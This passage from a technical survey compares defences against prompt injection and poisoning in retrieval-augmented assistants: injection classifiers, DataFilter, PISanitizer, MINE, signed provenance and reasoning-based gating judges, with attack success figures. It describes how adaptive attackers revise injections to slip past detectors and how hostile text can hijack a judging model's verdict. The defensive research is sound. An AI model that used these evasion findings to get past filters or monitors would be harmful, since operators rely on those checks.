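On 2,350 real blogs, product documents and forum pages, adaptive injections raised the attack success rate from 22.7% to 28.9% with no defence, and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all three defences. Guo and Wei leave testing against attackers who know the full prompt to future work, so this was a fairly mild test.

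A program judged whether each answer obeyed the injection. Three human raters mostly agreed with it, although the published counts add up to 1,400 answers while the paper says there were 1,200. The answering models were small or old by current standards. The pattern across the places where injections were hidden is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Trained injection classifiers

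Developers train injection classifiers on examples of injections and harmless text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen classifiers, from 2023 models to ones released in 2026 for agents. Agents read a lot of text that looks nothing like a web page, such as database records and confirmation messages. To collect harmless examples, Liu ran the correct tool calls for the tasks in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any model or attacker. Liu then planted injections in the data and reran the calls, so any output that changed must have contained an injection. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and answers to coding questions with injections inserted.

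The first column of figures below shows how often some of the classifiers flagged harmless AgentDojo outputs at their default thresholds. For the other columns, Liu adjusted each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of the harmless items.

| Classifier | False-positive rate, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
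| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message that only confirmed a password change. If one flagged output were enough to stop a task, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had very few false positives, whereas the 2024 version of Prompt Guard flagged every prompt in Xin and colleagues' test.

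No classifier did well on all three benchmarks, and a classifier's rank on BIPIA barely predicted its rank on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data partly explains this. It included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so PIGuard was trained on material very similar to that benchmark. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of these and 55.8% of the instructions that weren't in its training data. Training on the wording of an attack didn't help when that wording appeared inside an unfamiliar kind of document. An operator therefore needs to test a classifier on the kind of text that the system reads.

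Classifiers can also learn to react to particular words, much like a keyword filter. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding one word common in attacks raised refusals of harmless text by 40–50%, while matched ordinary words had no such effect. General safety models have the same weakness. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), one such model, Granite, was tested on harmless prompts from NotInject, a test set built around trigger words. It wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. According to *PIDS-Bench*, NotInject's creators warn that it may understate how often classifiers flag realistic prompts.

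Running several classifiers together doesn't solve the problem. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for web agents, found that a combination's false-positive rate was almost the sum of the individual rates, because the detectors flagged different harmless texts. The detectors also relied heavily on finding explicit instructions and often missed attacks without them, as in Zhou and colleagues' test of misplaced emphasis.

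Liu used fixed attacks and described the detection rates as upper bounds. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a much stronger attacker on the AgentDojo benchmark. The attacker was a language model that had information about the system's defences and kept revising its injections. Its attacks succeeded 100% of the time with no defence and 94% of the time with Prompt Guard 2.

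### Deleting the injection and keeping the rest

Dropping a whole document because of one bad sentence wastes everything else in it. Wang and colleagues' DataFilter tries to delete only the injection. It is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that reads the user's request and the untrusted text, then outputs the text without the injected part.

To train it, the researchers took about 19,000 examples from a public collection in which each request *u* came with some harmless data *x*. They inserted a request from another example into the data to make a contaminated version, *x*′. The training objective rewarded the model for reproducing the original:

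*L* = −log *p*( *x* | *u*, *x*′ )

Here *p* is the probability DataFilter gives to the clean text. The researchers also included the untouched examples so the model would learn to copy harmless text in full. Early versions sometimes deleted an injection and then made up an ending for the document. To prevent this, they cut some training texts short and taught the model to stop where those texts stopped.

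A filter needs the user's request as part of its input. In a preliminary experiment, a filter trained without it stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, but only by deleting all sentences that looked like instructions. Such a filter would also delete legitimate instructions, such as a to-do list in an email or most of a washing-machine manual.

DataFilter reduced an agent's success on harmless tasks only from 81.4% to 79.4%. Its protection depended on how far the attacker could adapt:

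| Attack on AgentDojo | ASR with no defence | ASR with DataFilter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording, with details about the user and model | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Written by people to mislead DataFilter | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Revised repeatedly by a language model | 100% | 83% |

Some of the successful injections in the last row were disguised as a necessary step in the user's task. DataFilter keeps text that seems relevant to the task, which helps it avoid removing harmless instructions but also makes it vulnerable to this disguise.

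PISanitizer also deletes injections, but it finds them by letting a model fall for them. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, start from the idea that an effective injection has to attract the model's attention. Their method has four steps:

1. Give a separate model the document and tell it to do whatever the document says.
2. Let it generate one token and measure how much attention that token paid to each token in the document.
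3. Smooth these weights and group nearby peaks, since an injected instruction usually occupies a continuous stretch of text.
4. Delete the group with the highest weight if it exceeds a threshold, then repeat up to five times in case there are more injections.

The model has many layers, each with several attention heads that measure attention separately. For each token *k*, PISanitizer averages the attention weights *a* over the *H* heads in a layer, then takes the highest average from any layer:

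*s*(*k*) = max over layers *l* of [ (1/*H*) Σ *a*(*k*, *l*, *h*) ]

Taking the maximum keeps a strong signal in one layer from being lost among many weak ones. The attacker then has a dilemma, because the more likely an instruction is to control the model, the easier it is for PISanitizer to find.

The researchers tested PISanitizer on six sets of long documents, mostly between 4,000 and 20,000 tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B as the answering model, a combination of common injection tricks succeeded 27% to 97% of the time without a defence and at most 1% of the time with PISanitizer. It deleted an average of less than one token per clean document, but in contaminated documents about a fifth of what it removed was legitimate text. This mattered most for code completion, where the score fell from 0.42 without an attack to 0.37 after PISanitizer had removed one.

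DataFilter did poorly on these long documents. Depending on the dataset, 0% to 30% of the same attacks succeeded. It also damaged clean text. When the task was to find which of 30 paragraphs matched a summary, accuracy fell from 100% to 33% without any attack. A rival team ran this test on the kind of text its own method was designed for, but the loss is too large to dismiss.

Geng and colleagues also tested PISanitizer against six adaptive attacks. Some repeated the injection, broke up the pattern of attention or told the sanitiser to do nothing. Others used automatic optimisation to make the injection attract less attention. None succeeded more than 4% of the time. The results are encouraging, but the same team designed both the defence and the attacks, and it did not test the kind of language-model attacker that defeated DataFilter.

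*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared both defences with six others. The attacker was a language model that made an injection subtler if the defence had caught it and more forceful if the answering model had ignored it, and it got past many of the defences. Good results on one task often didn't carry over to another. Runpeng Geng also led the PISanitizer project, so *PIArena* is not an outside test of PISanitizer.

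*PIArena* also describes a harder problem, in which the attacker wants the model to give a different answer to the user's question. The injection can then be just a false statement, and many defences became ineffective against it. DataFilter learned to remove extra requests, and PISanitizer looks for text that a model would obey. A plain sentence with the wrong valve setting contains neither.

### Keeping only what helps to answer the question

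A filter can keep only the sentences most relevant to the user's question, instead of looking for injections. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) uses this approach. The retriever has already chosen relevant passages by this point, but they may still contain irrelevant sentences.

MINE cuts the retrieved text into spans of at least 50 characters, usually a sentence or two. It represents each span and the question *q* as embeddings, then looks for a set of spans *C* with a high score:

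score(*C*) = −½ log( 1 − sim(*q*, *C*)² ) − α Var(*C*)

The first part rises as the set's average embedding becomes more similar to the question's. Phan and colleagues call it mutual information, a measure of how much you learn about one thing from knowing another, but under their simplifying assumptions it depends only on that similarity. The second part penalises a set whose spans are far apart in meaning, and α, which they set to 0.4, controls the size of the penalty.

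Suppose a set of replies about door seals has a similarity of 0.8 to the washing-machine question and a variance of 0.2. Its score is 0.51 − 0.08 = 0.43. Adding a demand to write a shoe advertisement might lower the similarity to 0.7 and raise the variance to 0.4. The score would then fall to 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.18, so MINE would rank the set without the demand higher.

MINE gives each span a weight and adjusts all the weights together over 20 steps, because checking every possible set of spans would take too long. It keeps the five highest-weighted spans from a short text or 40 from a long one, and puts the most relevant first.

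The tests used 694 questions, first with short texts and then with versions that a language model had expanded to about 4,000 words. The table shows the results with Llama-3.1-70B. The results for fixed attacks are averaged over five kinds of attack, and the adaptive attacker knew the algorithm and all its settings.

| Text | Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, MINE | Correct answers, MINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
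| Short | Fixed | 70.5% | 0.6% | 91.9% |
| Short | Adaptive | 90.2% | 4.8% | 85.5% |
| Long | Fixed | 75.5% | 0.4% | 89.3% |
| Long | Adaptive | 98.9% | 23.2% | 65.1% |

The penalty for variance was useful, since ranking the spans by similarity alone left an average attack success rate of 7.6% against the fixed attacks on short texts. MINE also reduced accuracy on clean short texts only slightly, from 92.5% to 92.2%.

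The adaptive attacker planted two passages on the document's topic. MINE keeps 40 spans in long texts, so one of the planted passages is more likely to get through. Two competing defences had a lower attack success rate in this test, but they removed or blocked so much that the model answered fewer than a quarter of the long-text questions correctly.

Phan and colleagues note that documents planted to change an answer are on topic by design, and they treat stopping them as a separate problem. MINE might even put a falsehood first in the context, because a reply that gives the wrong valve setting is highly relevant. If five planted replies agree and one honest reply disagrees, the variance penalty could count against the honest one. The researchers did not test this.

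The method also needs a specific question. Every question-answering test used a question about a particular fact. If a user asks for a summary of a page, similarity to the request is a poor guide to which sentences matter. Code and tables are difficult too, because the way MINE splits text into sentences may leave an injection in the same span as legitimate text.

### Checking the source instead of the text

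A provenance check covers where a document came from and whether anyone has changed it since. It doesn't need to recognise an attack, so polite wording doesn't affect the result.

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, proposes such a system for government information services. A publisher signs each document with a cryptographic key. The signature covers a hash of the text, a short code calculated from it that changes if the text does. The system rejects documents with missing or forged signatures before indexing them. It also gives each source a level of trust τ, from 1.0 for published laws to 0.1 for unknown sources, and uses it in retrieval:

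*S*(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × τ(*d*)^α

With α set to 1, a public comment with a similarity of 0.9 and a trust level of 0.3 scores 0.27. An agency publication with a similarity of 0.6 and a trust level of 0.8 scores 0.48, so it ranks higher.

Patil tested RAGShield on 500 Wikipedia passages, 200 questions and 63 attack documents. Signature checks alone blocked every document from outsiders, including those with forged signatures. This follows almost directly from the rule that unsigned documents can't enter. Attackers with valid keys succeeded 8% of the time, and 11% when they also adapted to the system, the same as with no defence. A signature shows who approved a document, and that person may be dishonest or mistaken.

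RAGShield therefore adds checks on the content of new documents. One check flags a document that is similar, but not nearly identical, to a trusted document. With these checks, no attack using new documents succeeded, even when the attacker had valid keys and planted other documents to support the false claim. But 17.5% of attacks succeeded when an insider edited a document already in the index.

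The content checks alone also gave an attack success rate of zero for new documents, so this test doesn't show that the signatures added any protection. The check for similar documents doesn't compare their claims, so it might also flag a genuine amendment to a law, which covers the same subject as the old version but differs from it. The signatures and the competing defences were simulated, and the document collection was tiny.

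Patil also offers a mathematical guarantee, under which the ASR should be at most (1 − *p*) times its original level if a share *p* of the documents have valid signatures and the attacker can't forge one. This assumes that the ASR falls in proportion to the share of unsigned documents. However, Patil cites an attack in which five planted texts among millions of documents succeeded more than 90% of the time. A few unsigned documents on the right subject could therefore keep the ASR far above the guaranteed limit.

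The official list in He's LightRAG experiments is better evidence that source checks can work. But such a list suits building regulations better than the washing-machine question, where most of the useful advice may come from unsigned posts by strangers on a forum.

### Which defence works against which threat

The table shows how these defences perform against three threats: abuse, instructions to the model, and deception. "Untested" means none of the researchers named above measured that combination. The table omits perplexity checks because they tend to flag genuine forum posts more readily than fluent planted text.

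| Defence | Abuse | Instructions to the model | Deception | When the attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML sanitisation | Untested | Removes many hidden instructions but leaves visible ones | Untested | ASR rose from 12.0% to 15.8% |
| Unicode normalisation | Untested | Helps mainly with invisible and lookalike characters | Untested | ASR rose from 19.1% to 22.2% |
| Citation prompting | Untested | Reduces obedience to visible commands | Agents that cited sources still repeated planted claims | Tested only in combination |
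| Injection classifiers | Untested | Caught from under 1% to 100%, depending on the classifier and benchmark | Prevented 1 of 120 errors in one test | 94% ASR with Prompt Guard 2 |
| DataFilter | Untested | ASR below 5% in short texts, up to 30% in long ones | Many defences failed in a shared test | 83% ASR |
| PISanitizer | Untested | ASR of 4% or less | Many defences failed in a shared test | 4% ASR or less in its developers' own tests |
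| MINE | Untested | ASR of about 3% or less | Untested | 4.8% ASR in short texts, 23.2% in long ones |
| Provenance checks | Untested | Not tested separately | Signatures stopped outsiders but not insiders | 11% ASR with signatures alone |

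## How does a reasoning-based gate decide what to admit?

A reasoning-based gate uses a language model to judge what a passage would lead the assistant to do. An ordinary program then admits the passage, removes part of it, sets it aside or drops it. The procedure below combines features of several published systems. PromptArmor and gpt-oss-safeguard, the two closest examples, each have only some of those features.

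### From passage to action

The model needs four inputs:

- the passage, with its sentences numbered so that the model can refer to each one
- the source, including who publishes it and any commercial interest the system knows about
- the user's task
- a written policy that sets out what the operator allows and forbids

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard model classifies text under whatever policy the operator supplies. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends writing that policy in four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what breaks the policy and what doesn't, and short examples close to the boundary. It also advises avoiding words such as "usually" and stating which rule wins if two conflict. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens, about a page of text, work best.

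A gate's accuracy can depend heavily on whether its prompt defines what to look for. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked several models to detect injected instructions and found that GPT-3.5 couldn't interpret the term "prompt injection". Adding a definition to the prompt cut the share of attacks the model missed from 60% to 16%, but raised the share of harmless text it wrongly flagged from 0.06% to 11%.

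The model then answers a fixed set of questions about each sentence:

1. Does it address people or an AI system?
2. What would the reader or the assistant do after believing it?
3. Would that help with the user's task?
4. Who benefits, and does the text hide that interest?
5. Does it claim authority or evidence that it doesn't show?
6. Which rule in the policy applies?

It returns its verdict in a fixed format, such as a short record with the sentence number, the rule and the recommended action. A program reads the record and carries out one of four actions:

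- **Admit.** The passage enters the context, the index or the memory. The operator can attach conditions, as Ghadamyari and Habibi did when they required a citation for every sentence of the answer.
- **Remove a span.** The program deletes the sentences at fault and keeps the rest.
- **Quarantine.** The program holds the passage outside the context, index and memory until a person or a stronger model has checked it. The assistant answers the current question without it.
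- **Drop.** The program discards the passage.

If the model's output doesn't fit the format, the safest default is to quarantine the passage, so that the program neither admits nor discards it without a judgment.

### A page about router repair

Suppose a user asks why her router keeps restarting and how to fix it. The retriever finds a page on a repair site with these three pieces of advice:

1. "Unplug it NOW. Never open the power adapter, and ignore anyone who tells you to."
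2. "If the router restarts when it's hot, clear the dust from its vents."
3. "As network engineers, we find that constant restarts nearly always mean a worn-out router. Most professionals would choose the Halden R5."

The Halden R5 is an invented product. The site's owner also runs the shop that sells it, and the site doesn't name any engineers. Rule A of the operator's policy allows safety instructions for people, however blunt, and Rule B forbids promotion presented as independent advice.

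A keyword filter might delete the safety order because it contains "ignore anyone who tells you to". The product recommendation would probably pass keyword, toxicity and injection filters. The gate's questions lead to the opposite result:

| Question | Safety order | Product recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | The person repairing the router | The router's owner |
| What would follow from believing it? | She unplugs the router and leaves the adapter closed | She buys a new router |
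| Does that help with the task? | Yes, it protects her during the repair | Only a little, since she asked how to fix the router |
| Who benefits? | The reader | The site's owner, who doesn't mention the shop |
| Does it claim support that it doesn't show? | No, and the danger is common knowledge | Yes, from unnamed engineers and "most professionals" |
| Which rule applies? | Rule A | Rule B |
| Action | Admit | Remove the span |

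The model would also admit the advice about the vents. Its record for the recommendation might look like this:

`{"item": 3, "action": "remove_span", "rule": "B", "confidence": "high"}`

This verdict depends on information that isn't in the passage. Without information about who owned the shop, the model would have only an unsupported recommendation to judge, which an honest enthusiast might also write. The gate could then admit it on condition that the answer attributes it to the site. If the user had asked which router to buy, the recommendation would be relevant, and the operator might prefer to keep it with a note that the seller wrote it.

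The questions also do little to catch an honest-looking mistake. If the page gave the wrong voltage for a replacement adapter, the sentence would still address the right person, appear to help with her task and benefit nobody in particular.

### What a language model adds

A reasoning-based gate's clearest advantage over a filter that sees only the passage is that it can compare the passage with the user's task. Shi and colleagues argue that an injected instruction usually leads away from what the user wanted, so a model that knows the task can notice the mismatch even when the wording looks harmless. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay for a recent transaction, and the transaction history contains a second, unrelated instruction.

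Asking whom a sentence addresses helps to separate manuals from attacks. But the product recommendation on the router page also addresses a human reader, so the gate also needs the question of who benefits. An operator could put this question in a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, but OpenAI's published tests of the model's classification used moderation policies and chat data. They don't show how well it would detect a hidden commercial interest on a web page.

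A language model can also apply a rule that was not in its training data. To change what a toxicity classifier counts as toxic, developers need new labelled examples and have to retrain it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator edits the policy, and the next verdict follows the new version. An operator who discovers a wave of fake repair shops could add a rule the same day.

This flexibility can reduce accuracy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform the model. According to the user guide, accuracy can also fall by a small but meaningful amount when the prompt contains several policies. An operator with one stable definition and plenty of examples may be better off training a classifier.

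### Three designs for the judge

The model in a gate can write out its reasoning, return only a verdict, or score a list of possible answers without generating text. All three designs can receive the same passage, task and policy, but they give the operator different things to check.

#### Writing out the reasoning

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their reasoning before classifying a conversation. The models judge whether a user's prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The training method shows how a guard can learn to reason, although these models were not designed to judge retrieved passages.

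The researchers started with four collections of prompts and replies that already had safety labels. They gave GPT-4o each example with its correct label and asked it to write the reasoning that led there. This produced about 127,000 examples with 460,000 steps. They then trained a smaller model to generate the reasoning *R* and the labels *Y* from an instruction *I*, a prompt *X* and a reply *S*:

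*L* = −E[ log *p*( *R*, *Y* | *I*, *X*, *S* ) ]

Next, they had the trained model answer each example several times and kept those it got right only some of the time. They trained it to prefer the right answers and the reasoning that preceded them. Examples with more wrong answers got more weight, with weights from 0.8 to 1.2.

GuardReasoner has no fixed list of harms, so it can describe a kind of harm that its developers didn't name. The largest version generates about 260 tokens per case, compared with 17 for a similar model without reasoning.

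The gpt-oss-safeguard models also write out their reasoning, but take their rules from the operator. The operator puts the policy in the system message and the text to be judged in the user message. There is no separate place for the user's task, so an operator who wants the model to compare the text with the task has to add the task, preferably to the system message to keep it apart from the untrusted text. The model writes its reasoning in one channel and its verdict in another. The operator chooses low, medium or high reasoning effort and sets the format of the verdict, which can be a single digit, a category or a record with a short rationale. OpenAI recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person.

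A written explanation helps a reviewer find the rule and the sentence behind a decision, but it doesn't prove how the model reached that decision. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including policy language that doesn't match the policy supplied. On the router page, a reviewer would need to check that Rule B exists and that the recommendation breaks it.

Explanations can also persuade the people who are supposed to check them. Liu and colleagues showed three annotators GuardReasoner's explanations for cases where it had disagreed with the original labels, then asked them to relabel those cases. With the new labels, the largest model's score for detecting harmful prompts rose from 81% to 90%. The researchers see this as evidence that the explanations help to find labelling mistakes, and some of the original labels probably were wrong. But the annotators had just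 read explanations supporting GuardReasoner's answers, and they reviewed only cases that had counted against it, so its score could hardly have fallen.

#### Returning only a verdict

An operator can ask a language model for only its decision. The model card for *CoPE-B-A4B*, a content-moderation model, describes a prompt that contains a policy and a text. The model answers "1" if the text meets any of the policy's criteria and "0" if it doesn't. *General Decision Models* (2026) used a similar approach to get probabilities from ordinary language models, instructing them to return one JSON record with a probability for every option and no explanations.

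PromptArmor uses a language model to decide whether a piece of data contains an injected instruction. If it does, the model also copies out the instruction, and a program finds and deletes it from the data. The copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the program searches for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them. This loose matching could also delete legitimate text between the words.

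The format of the answer doesn't show whether the model reasoned first. A gpt-oss-safeguard model can return a single digit after a long passage in its reasoning channel, and Shi and colleagues ran PromptArmor with both reasoning and non-reasoning models. They also tested three sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning. In the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning lowered the share of missed attacks from 27% to 16%. The 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors in either mode. The 0.6-billion-parameter model flagged 63% of clean data without reasoning and missed 76% of attacks with it. In this test, a capable enough model could make the comparison without writing it out, and reasoning didn't make a very small model reliable.

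#### Scoring fixed answers

A decision model assigns a probability to each answer on the caller's list. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) describes how the caller can add a sentence to each option explaining when that option applies. For the router page, the caller might ask what to do with the third piece of advice and list the four actions as options.

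The best-known example is Jev, which TypeSafe AI opened to early users in September 2026. TypeSafe says Jev isn't a language model but hasn't published its architecture or training data, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026). Some other decision models are language models that developers have adapted. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested five unmodified Qwen models by labelling the options with letters and reading how strongly each model favoured each letter as its next token. The same language model can therefore act as a verdict-only judge or a decision model, depending on how the operator reads its output.

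Jev also returns a confidence score, which *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives as:

*c* = ( *p*(max) − 1/*K* ) / ( 1 − 1/*K* )

Here *p*(max) is the highest probability and *K* is the number of options. The score is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If "remove a span" is one of four options and has a probability of 0.70, the confidence is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. With only two options, the same probability gives a confidence of 0.40. An operator who sets a threshold for one question therefore can't assume that it suits a question with a different number of options.

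To turn these scores into a gate, the program accepts decisions whose confidence meets a set threshold and sends the rest to a stronger model or a person. A threshold is harder to apply to a written verdict, where "high confidence" may be just another phrase the model has generated. But a decision model gives no reasons, so a reviewer can't see whether it rejected the router recommendation because of the hidden shop or because of the word "professionals". It also can't quote the sentence at fault, so the operator has to ask about each sentence separately or offer the sentences as options. The scores can also vary slightly between runs. In one test, 4 of Jev's 510 answers changed when researchers repeated the same requests.

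### An evaluation agent that combines scores

Some systems described as agents do not use a language model to reason about what a document is for. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation agent" that checks retrieved documents and the answer by combining scores from smaller tests into one "Trust Index".

Before the main model answers, the agent checks each document for five signs of poisoning: suspicious phrases, odd formatting, internal contradictions, contradictions with the other documents, and a meaning far from that of the other documents. After the model answers, another test measures whether the documents support the answer. It uses natural language inference, in which a classifier judges whether one text supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another.

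The agent calculates the index from a factuality score *F*, a score *C* for agreement among the documents and an estimated probability of poisoning *P*:

*T* = 0.40*F* + 0.35*C* + 0.25(1 − *P*)

It distrusts anything below 0.5. The probability of poisoning can lower the index by only 0.25, so an otherwise convincing answer could pass even with an obviously poisoned document. To prevent this, the agent multiplies the index by a further factor when *P* is above 0.70:

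*d*(*P*) = 1 − 0.4( *P* − 0.70 ) / 0.30

In the researchers' example, *P* is 0.9, but the index of 0.59 would pass without the factor. The factor of 0.733 lowers the index to 0.43, so the agent flags the answer.

Giri and colleagues tested the agent with questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. In each test, 15 of the 100 cases had a poisoned source document.

| Change to the document | Poisoned cases detected |
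|---|---|
| Added instruction | 100% |
| Added contradiction | 53% |
| Misleading qualifier | 20% |
| Changed name or number | 0% |

In a mixed test, the agent was 91% accurate, but trusting every document would have scored 85% because most cases were clean. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the phrase rules that helped catch the added instructions, so the 100% result may not hold for other wordings. They attribute the failures to the method itself and suggest adding an outside source of facts.

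The agent's judgement also depends on the answering model's style. Cautious openings such as "Based on the provided context" lowered the factuality score even when the answer was correct. With Qwen 3.5, which writes this way, the agent wrongly flagged so many clean cases that its accuracy fell to 71%. An operator who changes the answering model would have to set the threshold again.

The evaluation agent would probably let through the product recommendation on the router page. The recommendation contains no instruction to the model and needn't contradict the advice about dust, and the agent doesn't check who profits from it.

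### When the text misleads the gate

The judge has to read a hostile passage to assess it, so the passage can mislead the judge as well as the assistant. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) found in *Reasoning Hijacking* that untrusted text can corrupt a model's judgement without changing its assigned task, so the text can get past defences that check for a change of task.

A gate can therefore reach a wrong verdict whether or not it writes out its reasoning. *DecisionRobust* (2026) reports that injected text could also change the answers of decision models, though not always to the answer the attacker wanted. When a gate can only admit or drop a passage, however, changing a "drop" verdict always gives the attacker the intended one, "admit".

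Operators can limit the damage by giving the judge no tools, no memory and no access to private data. A misled judge can then return a wrong verdict, but it can't send an email or leak a file. The wrong verdict may still let the hostile text reach an assistant that has tools. A hostile passage could also affect the verdicts on harmless passages that the judge reads at the same time. Judging each passage separately avoids this, but the judge then misses faults spread over several passages.

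A fixed output format also gives some protection. The program accepts only the listed actions, so the judge can't pass new instructions to the assistant through its verdict. PromptArmor's deletion step is similarly protected because the program only cuts text from the original document, though a misled judge could still make it delete something useful. If the format includes a written rationale, the operator should keep it for reviewers and out of the assistant's context, since it may quote the hostile passage.

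Restricting the judge to fixed outputs can't make it choose the right action. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, found that hostile content rarely made Jev choose the attacker's option but did shift its probabilities, and concluded that fixed outputs change the risk without eliminating it. If a gate uses a threshold, even a small shift can change whether it admits a passage that was already close to that threshold.

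The operator can also use a separate model as the judge, so that a hostile passage has to mislead two models with different jobs. The assistant works on the user's task, while the judge checks for signs of interference with it. Shi and colleagues found that this division could help even when both roles used the same model. Attackers achieved 55% of their goals against an undefended GPT-4.1 agent, and none when another instance of GPT-4.1 screened the data. An automated attacker that revised its wording against the defended agent succeeded 0.3% of the time.

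This seems to require a capable judge. In Alimaskina and colleagues' experiment, PromptArmor achieved very little with the smallest model. A persistent attacker got most injections past DataFilter. Two models may also share weaknesses, particularly if they come from the same developer, and an attacker who can query both can keep revising a passage until it gets past them.

Training a model to judge content doesn't necessarily make it harder to mislead. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could trick its models into saying a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the attempts, compared with 78% for the general model it was based on. The smaller one resisted 51%, compared with 64% for its base model. OpenAI doesn't yet know why the safeguard models did worse. It ran this test in a chat setting, which the safeguard models weren't intended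 for, so the figures don't measure how often hostile text would change a verdict. The test is still relevant because the text that gpt-oss-safeguard classifies also arrives in the user message.

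## Does reasoning perform better than the partial defences in direct tests?

The partial defences usually work better when an operator adds a model that judges what a passage means. Used alone, such a model has performed worse than simpler checks in several direct tests. Few of these tests had a model write out its reasoning, and even fewer compared that with having the same model answer directly.

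### A decision model alongside the usual cleaning

Ghadamyari and Habibi made the fullest comparison. They built forum pages from Reddit threads, one for each of 1,000 questions, and inserted a harmless instruction into a second version of each page. The instruction might be to include a marker word, recommend a product or answer in another language. They put it in one of nine places, from the visible text to image descriptions and other page code. Llama-3.1-8B then answered each question from the retrieved passages, with a warning in its prompt not to follow any instructions in them.

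The partial defences were sanitisation, Unicode normalisation and citation prompting, the same three that Guo and Wei had combined. The gate used Kev-4B, an open decision model with 4 billion parameters and no extra training for this task. Kev read each page's HTML and scored it for instructions to an AI, and a program dropped any passage that scored above 0.5. The researchers also trained a word-based detector with TF-IDF, a formula that gives the most weight to words common in one text and rare in others.

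The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), the false-positive rate (FPR) on hard negatives, and the share of questions that got a relevant answer when there was no attack.

| Defence | ASR | FPR | Relevant answers, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt only | 27.9% | – | 87.3% |
| Three partial defences | 13.6% | – | 85.6% |
| Kev alone | 16.8% | 2.2% | 89.2% |
| Word-based detector alone | 15.6% | 1.1% | 89.4% |
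| Partial defences and word-based detector | 10.6% | 1.1% | 84.8% |
| Partial defences and Kev | 5.7% | 2.2% | 86.2% |

Kev alone did slightly worse than the partial defences and no better than the word-based detector. The detector had an advantage because its training examples included the eight templates that the researchers used for the hard negatives. But adding Kev to the partial defences helped much more than adding the detector. Kev stopped 86 attacks that had succeeded without it, while 8 others succeeded only with it.

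The results for each hiding place show why the combination worked so well.

| Place of the instruction | No gate or cleaning | Partial defences | Kev alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 43% | 42% | 22% | 25% |
| Hidden text | 26% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| Text placed off the screen | 32% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Image descriptions | 38% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Labels for screen readers | 29% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
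| Titles of vector graphics | 36% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Text with zero-width characters | 1% | 39% | 0% | 7% |
| Lookalike letters | 20% | 18% | 8% | 9% |
| Code blocks | 25% | 23% | 10% | 9% |

Sanitisation removed nearly all the instructions in page code, and Kev caught very few of the instructions in image descriptions and screen-reader labels. Kev helped most with visible text, code blocks and lookalike letters, where the partial defences did almost nothing. With both kinds of defence, a quarter of the visible instructions still succeeded. Each row covers only about 110 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

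Sanitisation and normalisation alone had already reduced the ASR to 13.1%, and adding citation prompting made no difference. Citation prompting seemed to help much more in Guo and Wei's tests, perhaps because their system enforced the citations, whereas this one didn't check for them.

The gate didn't seem to make ordinary answers worse. A language model compared each answer with the most popular human reply in its thread and judged that they agreed in 50.1% of cases with the partial defences alone and 51.4% with Kev added. This is a rough measure, since many forum questions are matters of opinion.

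### A cleaning step that repaired an attack

Unicode normalisation made one attack more successful. The attack disguised instructions with zero-width characters, which can break up words for a model as well as for a filter. Without any cleaning, only 1 of 109 disguised instructions succeeded, because Llama-3.1-8B couldn't parse them. After sanitisation and normalisation removed the extra characters, 35 succeeded.

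By contrast, Guo and Wei had found that normalisation reduced the success of such attacks. Their answering models may have been better at reading the broken-up text, leaving less for normalisation to repair. Either way, normalising disguised text isn't enough if nothing then checks it. With Kev added, the success rate for these instructions fell to 7%.

### Larger judges

The researchers also tried three ordinary language models in place of Kev. Each received the user's question, the passage and the gate's questions, and returned only scores. The AUROC here measures how well those scores separate attack passages from all other retrieved passages.

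| Judge | AUROC | Median time per passage | Cost per 1,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.94 | 76 ms | $0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 903 ms | $0.034 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.99 | 1,147 ms | $0.148 |
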